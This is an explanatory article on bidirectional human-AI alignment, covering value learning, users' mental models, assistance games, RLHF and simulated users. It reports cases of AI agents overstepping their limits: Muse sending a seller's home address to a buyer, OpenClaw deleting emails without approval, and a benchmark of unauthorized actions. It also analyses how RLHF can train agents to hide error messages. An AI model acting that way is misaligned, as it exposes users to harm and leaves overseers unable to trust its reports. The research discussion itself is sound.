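# Bidirectional alignment between AI systems and their users

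## What it means for alignment to run in both directions

Bidirectional alignment is an approach to AI safety that covers the user as well as the system. AI alignment usually means getting AI systems to pursue what people want, mostly by changing the system's training, instructions, or limits. Researchers who take the bidirectional view add the task of making sure users have an accurate picture of how the system works and where it fails. On the strongest version of this view, interactive use of AI is safe only when both tasks succeed.

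A botched sale on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026 shows how both sides can go wrong at once. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, was selling a keyboard and had switched on Muse, a personal agent from Meta. An agent is an AI program that acts through its user's accounts as well as answering questions. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Muse agreed a price with a buyer and sent him Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse texted "yep I'm here!" Robb knew none of this. He had entered the address as a pickup location but said he never gave Muse permission to share it. It was unclear at first who had erred. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse might have acted on authorization it already had.

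Regardless of what the permissions allowed, the agent and Robb misunderstood each other. The agent acted against Robb's wishes, which included deciding for himself who learned where he lived. Robb did not expect that putting his address in a form and giving the agent access to his account would lead it to invite strangers to his home. Correcting either misunderstanding might have prevented the trouble. An agent with a better estimate of his wishes would have asked first, and a user who knew that the agent closed sales by itself could have withheld the address. The case therefore illustrates both kinds of misunderstanding, but it does not show that a user is protected only if both are corrected.

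People with general expertise in AI can still misjudge a particular product. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, told an open-source agent named OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox the agent started deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone, as Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue explained that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when an agent shortens its record of a long session to fit its working memory. Yue had told the system what she wanted, so its fault was losing that information. Her mistake was expecting the agent to handle a large inbox as it had handled the small one.

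Such mistakes do more harm when agents make them. Roy Ka-Wei Lee notes in The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) that people can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an assistant that misunderstands them may disclose something sensitive before they notice. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues, who tested four leading models on 286 everyday tasks that each offered an authorized and an unauthorized route. In 19.2% of 6,864 runs, the agent took at least one action its user had not authorized. The researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so this is not a rate for ordinary use. Success at the task was uncorrelated with overstepping, which suggests that more capable agents will not automatically respect their users' limits.

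### The framework and the review behind it

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the two-way view, a framework of two connected processes. "Aligning AI to humans" means using what people specify to train, steer and customize AI. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people adjust their thinking and behaviour, and aims to help them understand, criticize and work with these systems. One could object that the second label implies that people should conform to machines. *Position* (2025), the group's shorter argument for the framework at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, uses "aligning humans with AI" instead.

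Shen and colleagues criticize earlier research for treating alignment as static and one-way, when people's aims shift as they use a system. They cite a study in which AI assistance changed how people wrote and how they perceived their writing, which created new requirements for writing assistants. By this argument, a system fitted only once to its users' aims would gradually stop fitting them.

The framework sorts research under four questions, two for each direction:

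1. Which values do people want AI to respect, and how do they specify them? They may state principles, rate outputs or explain themselves in conversation. A system can also draw inferences from the options they discard.
2. How do developers build those values into AI? They can work through training data, through the learning procedure or through prompts at the moment of use, and can aim at people in general or at one group or person.
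3. How do people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI? This takes in courses, explanations of outputs, audits, and the adjustment of trust to a system's track record.
4. How do people and societies change their behaviour in response? Here the framework places the division of work between people and AI, along with effects on jobs, creativity, relationships and regulation.

*Human-AI Alignment*, a NeurIPS tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), breaks these down into 11 sub-questions and 27 dimensions. The framework is much broader than the safety claim. For example, the fourth question includes whether AI displaces workers, which has little to do with whether Robb understood his agent. The safety claim draws mainly on the third question and on the part of the fourth about how people delegate.

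The framework is based on a literature review. The team collected 34,213 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024, mostly from conferences on human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning. A keyword screen reduced these to 2,136, and the team kept 411 that could help answer six questions about human values and AI. Hua Shen coded all 411, and twelve colleagues divided the same papers among themselves, so two people coded each paper. Their joint agreement was 0.78, not corrected for agreement by chance.

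The review found gaps on both sides. Research on the system's side relied heavily on explicit feedback. Much less of it dealt with implicit signals, adapting a system during use, or evaluation by people rather than automatic tests. Some values, such as loyalty and environmental protection, did not appear in the corpus. On the human side, many studies tried to explain an AI system's individual decisions, but few dealt with teaching people the general skills of understanding and questioning AI. Most studies of collaboration also treated AI as an assistant less capable than its user, an assumption that has become less accurate.

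These paper counts show where researchers have put their attention, not which methods work. Shen and colleagues did not pool effect sizes or compare outcomes across the 411 papers, so a heavily studied topic may have produced mostly disappointing results, and a neglected one may include a single very effective method. Their paper includes a cautionary example from an earlier study by Shen and Ting-Hao Huang, which found that explanations developers considered effective did not help people detect a system's errors.

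The search itself may also have produced some of the gaps. The keywords included "trust", "explain" and "feedback" but no term for teaching or literacy, and four of the six selection questions concerned values and their place in AI. The listed sources included no education journals. The shortage of papers on teaching people about AI may partly reflect these choices, and the team acknowledges that it concentrated on computing. It also excluded speech interfaces, physical robots and autonomous vehicles, and the January 2024 cutoff came well before consumer agents such as Muse.

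A research community has since formed around the subject. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) proposed a special interest group for the spring 2025 meeting of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2026), the plan for a further workshop at CHI in Barcelona in April 2026, reports that the group drew more than 100 participants and that a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR received more than 100 submissions. One of the questions for the 2026 workshop was how to measure bidirectional alignment, so the field had a framework but not yet an agreed measure.

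### Values, mental models and reliance

Some of the groundwork comes from research on interactive intelligence, which studies the abilities that people and machines need, and develop, when they work together repeatedly. The Interactive Intelligence group at Delft University of Technology describes agents that "co-adapt and co-learn over time" with the people they serve, and it combines AI with the social sciences to build them (TU Delft, *Responsible Intelligent agents & Intelligent human/agent-agent interaction*). *Value alignment as a Sustainable Co-Learning Process* (Neerincx, 2023) applies co-learning to values. *Conversational Agents for Value Reflection* (Grauwde, Neerincx and Kudina, 2024) addresses public safety, where camera surveillance may protect people but harm their privacy.

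Shen and colleagues use "preference" to mean what a person's choices reveal. Following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, they define a value as a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations and guides choices within them. If Robb refused a low offer, he would reveal a preference about the price of a keyboard. Privacy is a value, and it would apply equally to his calendar or his medical records. People also rank their values, and the ranking matters when values conflict, as a quick sale and a private address did here.

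In value learning, a system infers what a user wants or cares about from choices, feedback or conversation. Its internal estimate, called a value model, may be as simple as a set of weights on competing goals. Choices alone can mislead. For example, a fitness program can record that someone has stopped exercising but not why. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed, in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, that systems and users talk about what the user wants and why. But Chen (2026), in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, reports from focus groups that probing for people's values often provoked negative emotions.

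The best-known way of using human judgements to train language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. First, people write examples of good responses, and developers train a language model to imitate them. Next, people rank several of the model's outputs from best to worst, and developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a given output. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the first model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. In this basic form, RLHF captures the judgements of the people who did the ranking. It carries no information about the particular person who later uses the system, such as Robb's wish to approve each buyer.

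The user's counterpart to the value model is a mental model, which is a working idea of what a system does, how it works and when it fails. According to *DoubleAgents* (2025), users need a good mental model to direct an agent, evaluate its work and decide how much to delegate. User education is anything that makes the mental model more accurate, from a course to a line of explanation on the screen. Some of it builds AI literacy, meaning general knowledge of what AI systems are, how developers make them and where they fail. Yue's case suggests that users also need product-specific knowledge.

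The purpose of user education is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raising or lowering trust across the board does not achieve this, since a user who rejects everything avoids overreliance (accepting wrong output) but also loses every correct answer. With an agent, accepting an action often means only not intervening, and users cannot reject an action they never hear about.

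Two other ideas have similar names. One is "reverse alignment", a programme for changing institutions that the economist E. Glen Weyl proposed and a coalition of 27 experts launched. *On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026) quotes its definition, which begins with "the ambitious creation and redesign of institutions, norms, skills and governance frameworks". The programme overlaps with user education because it includes skills. But it focuses on whether governments and organizations have adapted to AI well enough for society to benefit, and they could adapt that well while an individual user still misunderstood the agent on their phone.

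The other idea, which Degroot (2026) argues for in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, is that humanity should also align itself with the needs of intelligent machines. Degroot asks what people may owe to their "potential synthetic descendants". User education is meant to benefit the user, and takes no position on whether machines have needs. Users who understand a system better may well decide they should use it less.

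### The claim under test

The claim is that interactive use of an AI system is safe only if the system has a sufficiently accurate model of what the user values and the user has a sufficiently accurate model of how the system works. Both models are necessary, but the claim does not imply that together they are enough.

Testing the claim calls for a comparison of four conditions, which Robb's sale can illustrate.

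| Condition | What changes | How the sale might go |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | The agent sends out the address, and Robb does not expect it to |
| Value learning only | The agent learns that Robb wants to approve each buyer | The agent asks first, though Robb still does not know what else it can do unasked |
| User education only | Robb learns that the agent can close sales and share stored details | Robb withholds the address or watches the messages |
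| Both | Both of these | The agent asks, and Robb also knows where to check when it fails to ask |

Let N be the share of tasks that end safely with neither value learning nor user education, V the share with value learning only, U the share with user education only, and B the share with both. These shares distinguish three claims that are easily confused. The first is that each direction helps, which means that V and U are both higher than N. The second is that each is necessary, which means that B reaches a standard of acceptable safety, T, and V and U both miss it. The third is that the two strengthen each other, so that value learning adds more when users are educated than when they are not (B − U > V − N).

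Whether both directions of alignment are necessary is a separate question from whether they strengthen each other. Suppose that 50 tasks in 100 end safely with neither direction, 70 with either one alone, and 80 with both. The directions partly replace each other, since the first adds 20 safe tasks and the second only 10 more. But if at least 75 tasks must end safely, both are necessary. Now suppose that only 60 tasks end safely with either one alone. The directions then strengthen each other, since the first adds 10 safe tasks and the second adds 20 more, but if only 55 tasks must end safely, either one is enough.

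Writing on the subject tends to blur these statements together. *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (2025) presents both well-designed systems and literate users as necessary. *Co-Alignment* (2025) reports a 46% improvement in what it calls synergy when both sides adapt, and concludes that bidirectional alignment "may be essential" if AI systems are to become genuine partners. The test used surrogates in place of human participants. Even with people, such an improvement would support the claim that two-way adaptation helps, but would not show that it is necessary.

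Necessity is also harder to establish than benefit because an experiment can show only that one method of value learning fell short without one form of education, and a better method might have succeeded without it. Other safeguards can also affect the result. If Muse's software had blocked every message containing an address until Robb pressed a button, the address would have stayed private with no improvement in either model. A fair comparison therefore holds such safeguards constant across the four conditions. It also has to specify whose safety counts, because some of the harm fell on the buyer who waited outside with his family, and neither model was about him.

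Keeping the conditions separate takes some care. A system that asks its user about privacy also reveals that privacy is at stake, so value learning can unintentionally educate the user. Educated users may then give more informative feedback, which improves the system's value model. Researchers can detect this spillover only if they measure the accuracy of the system's model and the user's model separately from the outcome. They also need all four conditions, because comparing only "both" with "neither" doesn't show which direction produced the effect.

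## Formal models and simulations of a person and a system learning about each other

In a formal model, researchers can specify exactly what a system has learned about a user and what the user believes about the system, then change one while holding the other fixed and calculate the effect. With real users, they can only estimate both. But every result from a formal model depends on assumptions about how people choose, teach and reason. For example, some of the best-known models of value learning achieve their best results only if the user already understands the system.

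### Assistance games

The main model is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine pursue the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as an improvement on inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour by assuming they pursue those goals efficiently. That assumption rules out teaching, because someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible will never show a watching robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

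The game consists of a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, h, m; θ), where s is the state, h is the person's action, m is the machine's action, and θ describes what the person values. The person knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. Both try to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning, but they increase the total because a machine with a better estimate of θ can choose actions that bring more reward.

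Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants paperclips and staples. She makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Acting on that preference, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a machine designed on the assumption that people make whatever they like best will infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 at the start, but the machine estimates θ at 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

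The same arithmetic shows when teaching is worthwhile. Starting with two staples brings her 92(1 − θ) in total, and starting with one of each brings her 51. By symmetry, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the machine would make one of each only at θ = 0.5.

Her gain depends on an accurate mental model of the machine, because she has to know that it will generalize from two items to ninety and treat an even split as near-indifference. A user who did not know this would make the two staples she slightly prefers and receive ninety more. The best solution to the game therefore assumes that the user already has the knowledge user education is meant to provide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats both players as if someone could program them to follow a joint strategy, which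 is impossible with people. They suggest the calculation could still be useful "in training humans to be better teachers".

The example shows that teaching helps, but not that it is necessary. Without it, the person still gets 46.9, about 92% of what she gets by teaching. The rules also let the players communicate only through what they make. If the machine could ask her how strongly she preferred staples, it would get the same information without her needing any skill at teaching.

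A simulation in the same paper tested teaching in a larger setting. An algorithm played the person and steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were more valuable than others. The robot then acted alone from a random starting point. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. An "instructive" one visited several valuable areas. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of values, robots that saw instructive demonstrations came closer to the reward they could have earned by knowing the values from the start.

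These games are hard to solve because the calculation has to cover every belief the machine might hold. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues cut the work by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using the fact that the person already knows θ. Their method also dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational, and teaching still appeared in the solutions. In 2025, a method called AssistanceZero extended assistance games to larger problems.

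### Machines that expect to be taught

If people teach a machine through their actions, a machine designed to expect this can learn more from each one. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) built such a machine from models in cognitive science. The person in their model is "pedagogic", choosing actions partly for what they will reveal, and the robot is "pragmatic", interpreting each action as one the person may have chosen to inform it.

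In Fisac and colleagues' model, the probability that the person takes an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the best result the pair can expect after that action, including any improvement in the robot's later help, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The robot uses the same formula to update its estimate of the person's goal. Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the interpretation depends on Q, so the model solves for both together to find an equilibrium in which the person's way of teaching and the robot's way of interpreting fit each other.

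In ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen, a robot helps a person cook a dish she hasn't named. In one scenario she wants soup, but the robot's initial best guess is salad. She needs its help because she cannot purée tomatoes or toast bread. She waits when she could have added spinach. The pragmatic robot treats this as evidence for soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added the spinach. A robot that interprets her actions literally sticks with salad, and the meal fails.

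With four possible recipes and β set to 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the person ignores what the robot is learning. The advantage shrinks quickly when the simulated person chooses less reliably. The success rates were 70% and 38% at β = 2.5, and 29% and 24% at β = 1. The model also assumes that the person can work out the robot's current belief from its behaviour, and it treats any misjudgement as random noise. A consistently wrong mental model would be a different and probably more damaging kind of error.

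Another difficulty is that several equilibria can exist. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching the colours works, but so does the reverse, as long as both players follow the same convention. A shared goal does not determine which convention they use. People often converge on the obvious one, but when none is obvious, a new user has to learn the convention from somebody or by trial and error.

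Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined what happens when a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. Suppose a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed but doesn't know whether walking on the grass is, and it sees a person take the pavement. If she was only trying to get somewhere, her choice is weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, since people often take the pavement even when they don't mind walking on grass. If she was teaching, it is strong evidence, because she would have crossed the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was. A robot that wrongly assumes she was teaching will therefore be too confident that the grass is forbidden.

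Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake costs at least as much as the opposite one in any game where both players receive the same payoff. A "literal" person simply pursues her goal, and a "literal" robot assumes that she does. The payoffs rank as follows:

teaching person with teaching-aware robot ≥ teaching person with literal robot ≥ literal person with literal robot ≥ literal person with teaching-aware robot

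The proof uses only the definitions. The inequalities at the two ends hold because each robot is the best possible partner for the kind of person it assumes. The middle inequality holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who ignores it.

They then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people, collected in an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid with three colours of tile, and each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some earned points only for their own moves. Others were told that another person would watch their demonstration and that this learner's score would add to their bonus. As the theory predicts, the teaching-aware robot did badly with people who were not trying to teach. But even with people who were, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

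People asked to teach do not always do so, which explains only part of the gap. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. Using a model that predicted people's moves more accurately did not help. A model can predict well by getting the frequency of unmistakable actions right and still be wrong about the ambiguous ones, which are the ones that matter for inferring a goal.

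These participants believed they were teaching another person, so the data may not describe how people teach machines. The result still counts against building a system that relies on users to teach it without helping them do so. Milli and Dragan suggest helping people to teach, perhaps with simpler robots whose way of learning is easier to understand. Their suggestion is an argument for user education from within research on value learning.

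### How a false belief can pass for a preference

In all these models the person knows her own goal and has the facts right. Real choices also reflect mistakes, and behaviour alone does not show which parts are mistaken. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a set of goals and a "planner" that turns those goals into actions, including any biases and errors. The paper proves that any behaviour is consistent with any set of goals, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who always accepts a plan may like it and choose well, or dislike it and reliably choose badly.

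Armstrong and Mindermann show that the perverse explanation is barely more complicated than the true one, so a preference for simplicity does not rule it out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and reversing both the goals and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. Some useless explanations are even simpler than the true one, such as a person with no goals whose planner just produces the observed behaviour. More observations do not help either, because the proof already assumes that the machine can predict the person perfectly.

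The result does not make value learning impossible. People infer one another's goals all the time, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A system needs such assumptions too, and it cannot get them from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's list of departures from rationality includes false beliefs, and a small calculation shows how much trouble one false belief can cause.

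Suppose a system proposes a plan that saves time (+1) but uses up resources (−1). The choice resembles those in the Scout Exploration Game, an experiment in which people judged proposals from a team of robot scouts. The user puts weight w on time and 1 − w on resources, so the plan is worth u = w − (1 − w) to them. They accept it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2u)), so they usually, but not always, choose what is better for them. The system initially assigns probability 0.5 to w = 0.8 (a user who cares mostly about time) and 0.5 to w = 0.2 (a user who cares mostly about resources).

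The user's true weight is w = 0.8. If they know the facts, the plan is worth u = 0.6 to them and they accept it 77% of the time. If they wrongly think it saves no time, they count only its drawback, so u = −(1 − w) = −0.2 and they reject it 60% of the time.

A system that assumes the user is informed will misread this. An informed user with w = 0.2 would reject the plan 77% of the time, and one with w = 0.8 only 23% of the time. After a single rejection, the system assigns a probability of 77% to the wrong weight, w = 0.2. Further feedback tends to increase the error, because this user rejects such plans more often than not. If they reject six out of ten, the system's probability for the wrong weight rises to 92%, and if they reject twelve out of twenty, it passes 99%.

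One remedy is to correct the user's belief. Once the user knows that the plan saves time, they accept it in 77% of cases, and the system's original assumption becomes true. After eight acceptances and two rejections, the system assigns the correct weight a probability of more than 99%.

The other remedy is for the system to model the user's belief without trying to change it. If the system knows that the user sees no saving, it expects a rejection 60% of the time from a user with w = 0.8 and 83% of the time from one with w = 0.2. A rejection is therefore weak evidence for w = 0.2, and after one rejection the system still assigns a 42% probability to w = 0.8. The table compares the two ways of interpreting the same feedback.

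| Feedback from the mistaken user | Probability on the true weight if the system ignores the false belief | Probability on the true weight if the system models it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rejection | 23% | 42% |
| 6 rejections, 4 acceptances | 8% | 82% |
| 12 rejections, 8 acceptances | Under 1% | 95% |

Both remedies eventually lead the system to the right weight, so the example doesn't show that user education is necessary for accurate value learning. But once the user's belief is corrected, each of their decisions provides about four times as much evidence about the weight, on average, as when the system only models the mistake. Correction also improves the user's own decisions. With modelling alone, the system learns that the user would benefit from the plan, but the user still rejects it 60% of the time.

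Correction is also risky because it assumes that the system is right. If the plan did not actually save time, a persuasive explanation would replace the user's true belief with a false one, and the user's later acceptances would seem to confirm the system's mistake.

Modelling requires the system to find out what the user believes, and the user's choices may not reveal this. An informed user with w = 0.4 would value the plan at −0.2 and reject it 60% of the time, just as the mistaken user with w = 0.8 does. If the weight can take any value, no number of decisions about this plan will distinguish the two users. The system could distinguish them by offering another plan that both understand correctly, such as one that uses resources and clearly saves no time. But it would then need to know which plans the user understands, which also requires knowing what the user believes.

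### Raters who see only part of what happened

The same problem arises in RLHF, where people rate what they think a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only some of the evidence. In its main example, an AI agent installs graphics software on a computer and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so a clean log might mean that the agent never tried to install a component, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors.

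In the model, each rater has a probability distribution over what might have happened given what they saw. Raters compare two outputs by their expected value under that distribution, whereas standard RLHF assumes that they compare the true values. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the same events always produce the same observations, an agent that is best according to these ratings but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making its work look better than it is, and overjustification means reducing the work's true value to make a good impression.

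Excessive suspicion causes the second fault. In another of their examples, the default log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped the step, so the agent learns to print long logs that the rater would prefer not to read. Telling users to be more sceptical would therefore replace the first fault with the second.

Lang and colleagues also tested the second remedy, modelling the rater's beliefs, and found that even perfect knowledge of those beliefs may not be enough. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command, the ratings reflect only an average value for the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is, so they can't be used to work out how much the rater would mind the hiding. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty "ambiguity",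 and show that it disappears in some settings but allows seriously harmful behaviour in others.

In one study, standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of four small cases with a simulated rater, while a version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three. The paper attributes one of those three successes to luck, because its theory predicted that the ratings would not be enough to identify the best behaviour. It also proves that when the ratings leave no ambiguity about what the rater values, small errors in the system's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in its estimate of those values.

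All this assumes that the system has a reasonable model of the person's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a general definition of such models and notes that many of them can fit the same feedback. One of these is trivial but useless, because specifying it requires already knowing the person's values.

Even a system that knew both the user's values and their mistake would face a moral question about which wishes to act on. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who likes smoking only because they falsely believe it has little effect on their health. An AI could help them smoke, which serves a wish based on an error, or act on what they would want if they knew the truth, which overrides a choice they have made. Giving them accurate information avoids some of this dilemma because they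 can then make an informed choice, but it doesn't help when they reject the information or there is no time to provide it.

### Rewarding a whole interaction

An explanation usually costs the user something now and pays off later. Training that scores each response separately can miss this benefit. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, who drew on a September 2025 workshop of 70 researchers, propose scoring the whole interaction instead. Standard RLHF looks for a system whose individual outputs get the highest expected reward. Their alternative is to maximize

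E[ Σ r(xₜ, hₜ, mₜ; history before t) ]

where the sum runs over all steps of the interaction. At step t, xₜ is the situation, hₜ is what the person does and mₜ is what the AI does. The reward can depend on everything that happened earlier. So can the person's behaviour, which also reflects goals, beliefs and mental models that the system cannot observe.

In one example, a developer using a coding assistant accepts its suggestions quickly at first, checks them more carefully after some prove wrong, and relaxes again as the assistant becomes reliable. An assistant optimized only to have its next suggestion accepted has no reason to flag uncertainty. With a longer-term objective, flagging uncertainty can be the better choice if it leads the developer to check the right piece of code.

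In the worked example, an accepted plan is worth 0.6 to the user, and correcting their belief raises the acceptance rate from 40% to 77%, which adds about 0.22 per plan. If the burden of reading the explanation is 0.5 on the same scale, the explanation is a net loss for a single plan. By the third similar plan, the total gain exceeds this burden, provided the user remembers the explanation.

Chen and colleagues also define complementarity, which occurs when a person and an AI do better together than either would alone:

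r(x, h, m) > max( r(x, h, ∅), r(x, ∅, m) )

The symbol ∅ means that one partner does nothing. The reward again depends on the history. Complementarity does not guarantee safety, because a pair can outperform both of its members and still cause unacceptable harm, for instance if the person and the AI are each very unreliable alone.

The proposal specifies what to maximize but leaves open how to measure it. Nobody observes r directly, and a rating at the end of a long interaction may reflect the false beliefs that Lang and colleagues describe. The objective also gives the system an incentive to influence the user's later behaviour. That is desirable when the system does so by explaining things accurately, but the formula distinguishes explanation from manipulation only if the reward does.

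### A simulation in which both sides adapt

The worked example changes only one model at a time, whereas in *Co-Alignment*, by Li and Song, both partners adapted together in a simulated navigation task. An AI had to cross an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles on 20–30% of the squares, but could see only the 3-by-3 area around it. Its partner saw the whole map and could send short messages, such as a compass direction or a number of steps. The pair had at most 80 steps, gained 50 points for reaching the goal, and lost points for each step, collision and word.

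The BiCA method trains both partners to earn points while penalizing either one for moving too far from its original behaviour. Separate components learn a set of messages for the pair to use, map the partner's internal representation of the task onto the AI's, and occasionally give the partner guidance. Pairs trained this way reached the goal in 85.5% of trials, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted.

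The "human" in this comparison was a program. Its designers gave it some human-like limitations, such as a 5% chance of garbling a word and only a 10% chance of updating its messages after hearing from the AI or the instructor, but they trained it with the same kind of reinforcement learning as the AI. Its ability to adapt to the AI is weak evidence of whether a person could do so, or would want to.

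Besides fixing the partner's behaviour, the baseline also removed the message-learning component, the mapping and the instructor, so the 15-point gap could come from any of these changes. A pair with a fixed partner and a learned set of messages might have done nearly as well. The experiment also had no condition in which only the partner adapted, and it covers two of the four conditions needed to test whether both directions of adaptation are necessary.

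In the appendix, Li and Song report 15 variants of BiCA, each with one setting changed. They describe the environment as the same as in the main experiment, yet the variants reached the goal in only 3–16% of trials. Some changes were minor, such as a larger network, and opposite changes to the same setting both gave very low scores. They do not explain the discrepancy. All 15 success rates are also multiples of 1/32, which suggests far fewer trials than the 500 they describe for each variant. Until someone resolves these problems, the 85.5% figure is weak evidence even about programs.

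### How well simulated users match people

Li and Song's partner was a small purpose-built program. Most researchers now simulate the user with a language model instructed to play a person with a particular goal. This is much cheaper than recruiting people and lets researchers train systems on thousands of conversations. Whether the results apply to real users depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them.

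Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made the most direct comparison of simulated users with real people. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

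The simulators were too helpful, tending to give all the relevant details at once, where a person might just say that they needed to return something. People wrote only a few words in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour, outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Better prompting was not an easy fix either, since a prompt based on the study's findings lowered one model's score from 70.9 to 64.6.

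*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a system tuned on simulated users may serve these speakers less well without its developers noticing.

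*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators with detailed profiles of the users they represent can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. A simulator that gets the overall success rate wrong may still get a comparison right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues in which participants and their simulated counterparts showed similar trends.

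A simulation can show that value learning or user education helps if it gets the direction of the difference right, but testing whether both are necessary also requires accurate success rates. A simulated user who volunteers information and rarely objects can raise a success rate above the threshold for acceptable safety when real users would not.

A system trained with simulated users can adapt to their quirks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One copy was trained with a language model told to play a person, and another with a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people used pairs of assistants side by side for writing tasks. The study design followed that of CollabLLM, an earlier project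 that trained assistants on simulated conversations.

People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58% of the time. Yet the first assistant's training score, measured with its role-playing partner, had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. It scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator, so most of its improvement was specific to the partner it had trained with. Using a larger model as the role-player did not help, whereas a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

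These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose index gave low scores to simulators fine-tuned for realism. One of them, UserLM-8B, was also trained on real users' messages but scored only 62.0. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions about an order or a booking, which small fine-tuned models do poorly, while the users in the other study could chat more freely. A simulator that is good for one purpose may therefore be poor for another, so developers need to check it against people for its intended use. The 58% figure also measures which replies people liked, and these can include misleading ones.

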